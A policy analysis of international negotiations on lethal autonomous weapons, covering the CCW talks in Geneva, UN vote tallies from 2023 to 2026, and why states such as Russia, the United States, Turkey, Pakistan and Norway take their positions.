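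The majority then conceded a few words at a time. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the drafting in detail and openly favours a treaty. By Thursday evening someone had proposed an alternative to every operative part of the plan, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Later drafts called for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

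At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the text, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Both terms were removed between about two and half past three on Saturday morning. Just before five, the conference agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*.

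News agency reports support the main points of this account. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the softened agreement extends the talks for two years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding.

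The outcome fits the cynic's claim, but the consensus rule makes it hard to judge how strongly other governments felt. Once Russia had refused, India, Israel and Turkey did not need to block anything. The rule may also have made support for a treaty look stronger than it was, because a government that expects a Russian veto can call for a treaty without deciding whether it would join.

### Four votes at the United Nations

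No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so votes there show more openly which states object. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and it has asked for more in each resolution than in the last. The vote totals come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

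| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, disarmament committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' and others' views |
| November 2024, disarmament committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finishing the expert text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026, disarmament committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

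Support for these resolutions has hardly changed, even though their requests have become more demanding and the war in Ukraine has shown how useful military AI can be. But the resolutions are not binding, and "an instrument" doesn't have to be a treaty. Fewer states, 130, favour a legally binding instrument, and only 76 are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert text, according to campaigners' counts in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

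The same monitoring suggests that opposition is more common among states with more at stake. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, as saying that only about a dozen countries oppose a binding treaty. That is roughly 6 percent of UN members. But among the 26 countries that spoke most at the expert group's March 2026 session, eight, or 31 percent, did not support one. The two measures differ slightly, since failing to support a treaty is milder than opposing it. Still, many of the treaty's supporters evidently care less about it than its opponents do.

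### Positions that follow the arms industry

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the five votes against the October 2026 resolution. Israel has long made weapons that find targets by themselves, such as the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars. Israel abstained in 2023, when the vote was only on requesting a report, but voted against once the subject was negotiations.

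Turkey abstained in 2023 and by September 2026 was supporting guidelines over a treaty. Its position is equally easy to explain, since it makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, and exports larger armed drones. In 2021, a UN panel suspected the Kargu-2 of having hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. Its manufacturer says it cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

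India voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the opponents in 2026. Its objections are partly legal. In explaining its vote on a related resolution on military AI, India insisted that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and rejected any obligations under human rights law (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025). It voted for that resolution as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs.

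China, another major developer, says it favours a legal ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned narrowly. In papers submitted to the CCW, it limits them to weapons that nobody can stop after launch and that also teach themselves abilities their makers didn't expect. Even Russia's V2U, which has no radio link, would probably fall outside that definition. China can therefore call for a ban while giving up almost nothing it has or is likely to want soon. It also abstained in 2023.

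France, Germany and Britain have taken intermediate positions. In 2022 France and Germany, with five other European states, proposed banning autonomous weapons that could not comply with existing humanitarian law and regulating the rest. In 2023 Britain, the United States and others proposed draft articles based on existing law. All three countries have large arms industries, and neither proposal would require them to give up a weapon they could already use lawfully. None of the three voted against the October resolution.

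Ukraine didn't vote against the resolution in 2023 or 2026, even though it has more immediate use for autonomy in weapons than almost any other country. Løvold names only the opponents in 2026, so Ukraine may have abstained that year. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from European governments, some of which want rules, and it might not think a non-binding resolution is worth annoying them over.

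### States that don't fit

Mali and Niger voted against the 2023 resolution, although neither had an industry capable of building autonomous weapons. Both had military governments that were moving closer to Russia, which also voted no. Belarus, another opponent, depends heavily on Russia. These governments probably cared more about their alliance with Russia than about the weapon.

Pakistan is an apparent exception in the other direction, because it has nuclear weapons and its own drones but supports a ban on autonomous weapons. It was among the first governments to call for one, in 2013, and it spoke more than almost any other country at the March 2026 session. A ban would also restrict its main rival, India, which has a much larger economy and software industry and could probably build more and better autonomous weapons. Britain had a similar reason in 1907 for supporting a ban on dropping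 bombs from balloons.

The American position changed faster than American interests did. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2026, although it led in military AI in both years. The later resolution was more demanding, which explains some of the change. The rest is probably due to a new administration that is suspicious of the UN and of limits on AI in general. A country's interests may limit the positions its government is likely to take, but whoever is in office can still choose among them.

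The seven states behind the one-year plan, by contrast, include leaders of earlier bans. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico led the push for the nuclear ban treaty, and Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped organise the ban on cluster munitions. Governments that repeatedly promote bans seem to see doing so as part of their identity, much as Tannenwald thinks civilised states came to see nuclear restraint. The seven give up little by promoting bans, since none of them expects to fight a major war alone.

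Belgium was an early supporter of bans on several weapons, but it has stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty. It relies on nuclear weapons for protection, and American nuclear bombs are widely reported to be stored on its territory.

Norway is the most persuasive exception. It has a capable arms industry and is the only NATO country bordering Russia that remains a full member of the mine treaty. In October 2026 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". NATO membership may make Norway feel safe enough to do without autonomous weapons, although Poland and the Baltic states are also members and left the mine treaty. Norway's position is some evidence that conviction can matter even to a state with reason to use the weapon. The evidence would be strong only if Norway signed a treaty that really constrained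 its own drones.

### Whether cheap drones will shrink the coalition

Most governments could once support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving anything up. That is changing now that a basic version of Russia's Molniya drone, with some terminal guidance, reportedly costs a few hundred dollars. A small country with a dangerous neighbour may come to see autonomous drones as the best defence it can afford. The five European states that left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines made a similar judgement about mines.

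Cheap drones also increase the harm a small country has to fear from others, so they could make it more or less likely to support a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country once had no prospect of building the weapon, so g was 0. It would have supported any ban that prevented some harm. If cheap drones raise g to 3 and h to 6, it will support only a ban that removes more than half the threat (c > 1/2).

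Participation by the major producers matters more as the weapons get cheaper. A ban does little to protect Estonia if Russia doesn't join, or a country whose rival buys Turkish drones if Turkey doesn't. Small states could promote a ban while the weapons were expensive and experimental, hoping the great powers would join later, but they may wait for the great powers to go first if the weapons become cheap and effective.

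There is no clear sign yet that this is happening. Votes for the UN resolutions have held steady, and abstentions fell back after a rise in 2024. In March 2026 the African members of the CCW jointly stated their support for a legally binding instrument, although several African governments already use armed drones against rebels. But most of those drones have human pilots, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect them. The coalition won't face a serious test until autonomous versions are cheap, reliable and widely for sale.

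Some great powers could also join the coalition because cheap weapons threaten their expensive forces. Autonomous drones that cost a few thousand dollars threaten tanks, ships and airbases that cost millions or billions, and the United States owns more of these than any other country. An adviser today could repeat Meselson's argument that America shouldn't help develop a weapon that makes poorer enemies dangerous. The argument is weaker than it was in 1969, because the United States then had nuclear weapons to use in place of biological ones, whereas it now wants its own drones for a possible war with China. Drone technology is also spreading through civilian industry whether or not the Pentagon pays for it.

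### Influence on states that never join

Campaigners can reply that a treaty doesn't need every great power. The United States stayed out of the Geneva Protocol until 1975 but didn't use poison gas in the Second World War, and President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that it would not use gas first. It also partly complied with the mine treaty for many years without joining it. Bode and colleagues think that rules on autonomous weapons would be valuable even without China, Russia and the United States, and they recommend that willing states negotiate them outside the CCW. Løvold drew the same conclusion from the November conference.

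Both precedents have weaknesses. Fear of retaliation may explain some of the restraint in using gas, and American forces had little need for mines during most of the period when they avoided them. Other governments could also have detected violations fairly easily in both cases, but violations are much harder to detect with autonomous weapons.

A treaty could still affect outsiders through their customers and allies. If most buyers of Turkish drones had promised to keep a person in charge of each attack, Turkish companies would have a commercial reason to sell a version that required human control. American forces that expected to fight alongside European treaty members would have to plan around their partners' rules. Voters in some capable countries might also pressure their governments. Løvold reports that 94 percent of British respondents supported an international agreement to control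 AI weapons in a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. The question was broad enough that people could support an agreement without having decided what it should ban.

The effects of a weapons ban depend on which states join as well as how many. An agreement outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could include the prohibitions that Russia removed in Geneva, and a hundred governments might sign it within a year or two. If most of them had no drones, the United States and Russia could easily ignore them. Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and the larger European arms producers would be harder to ignore, because they would be giving up weapons they could have used.
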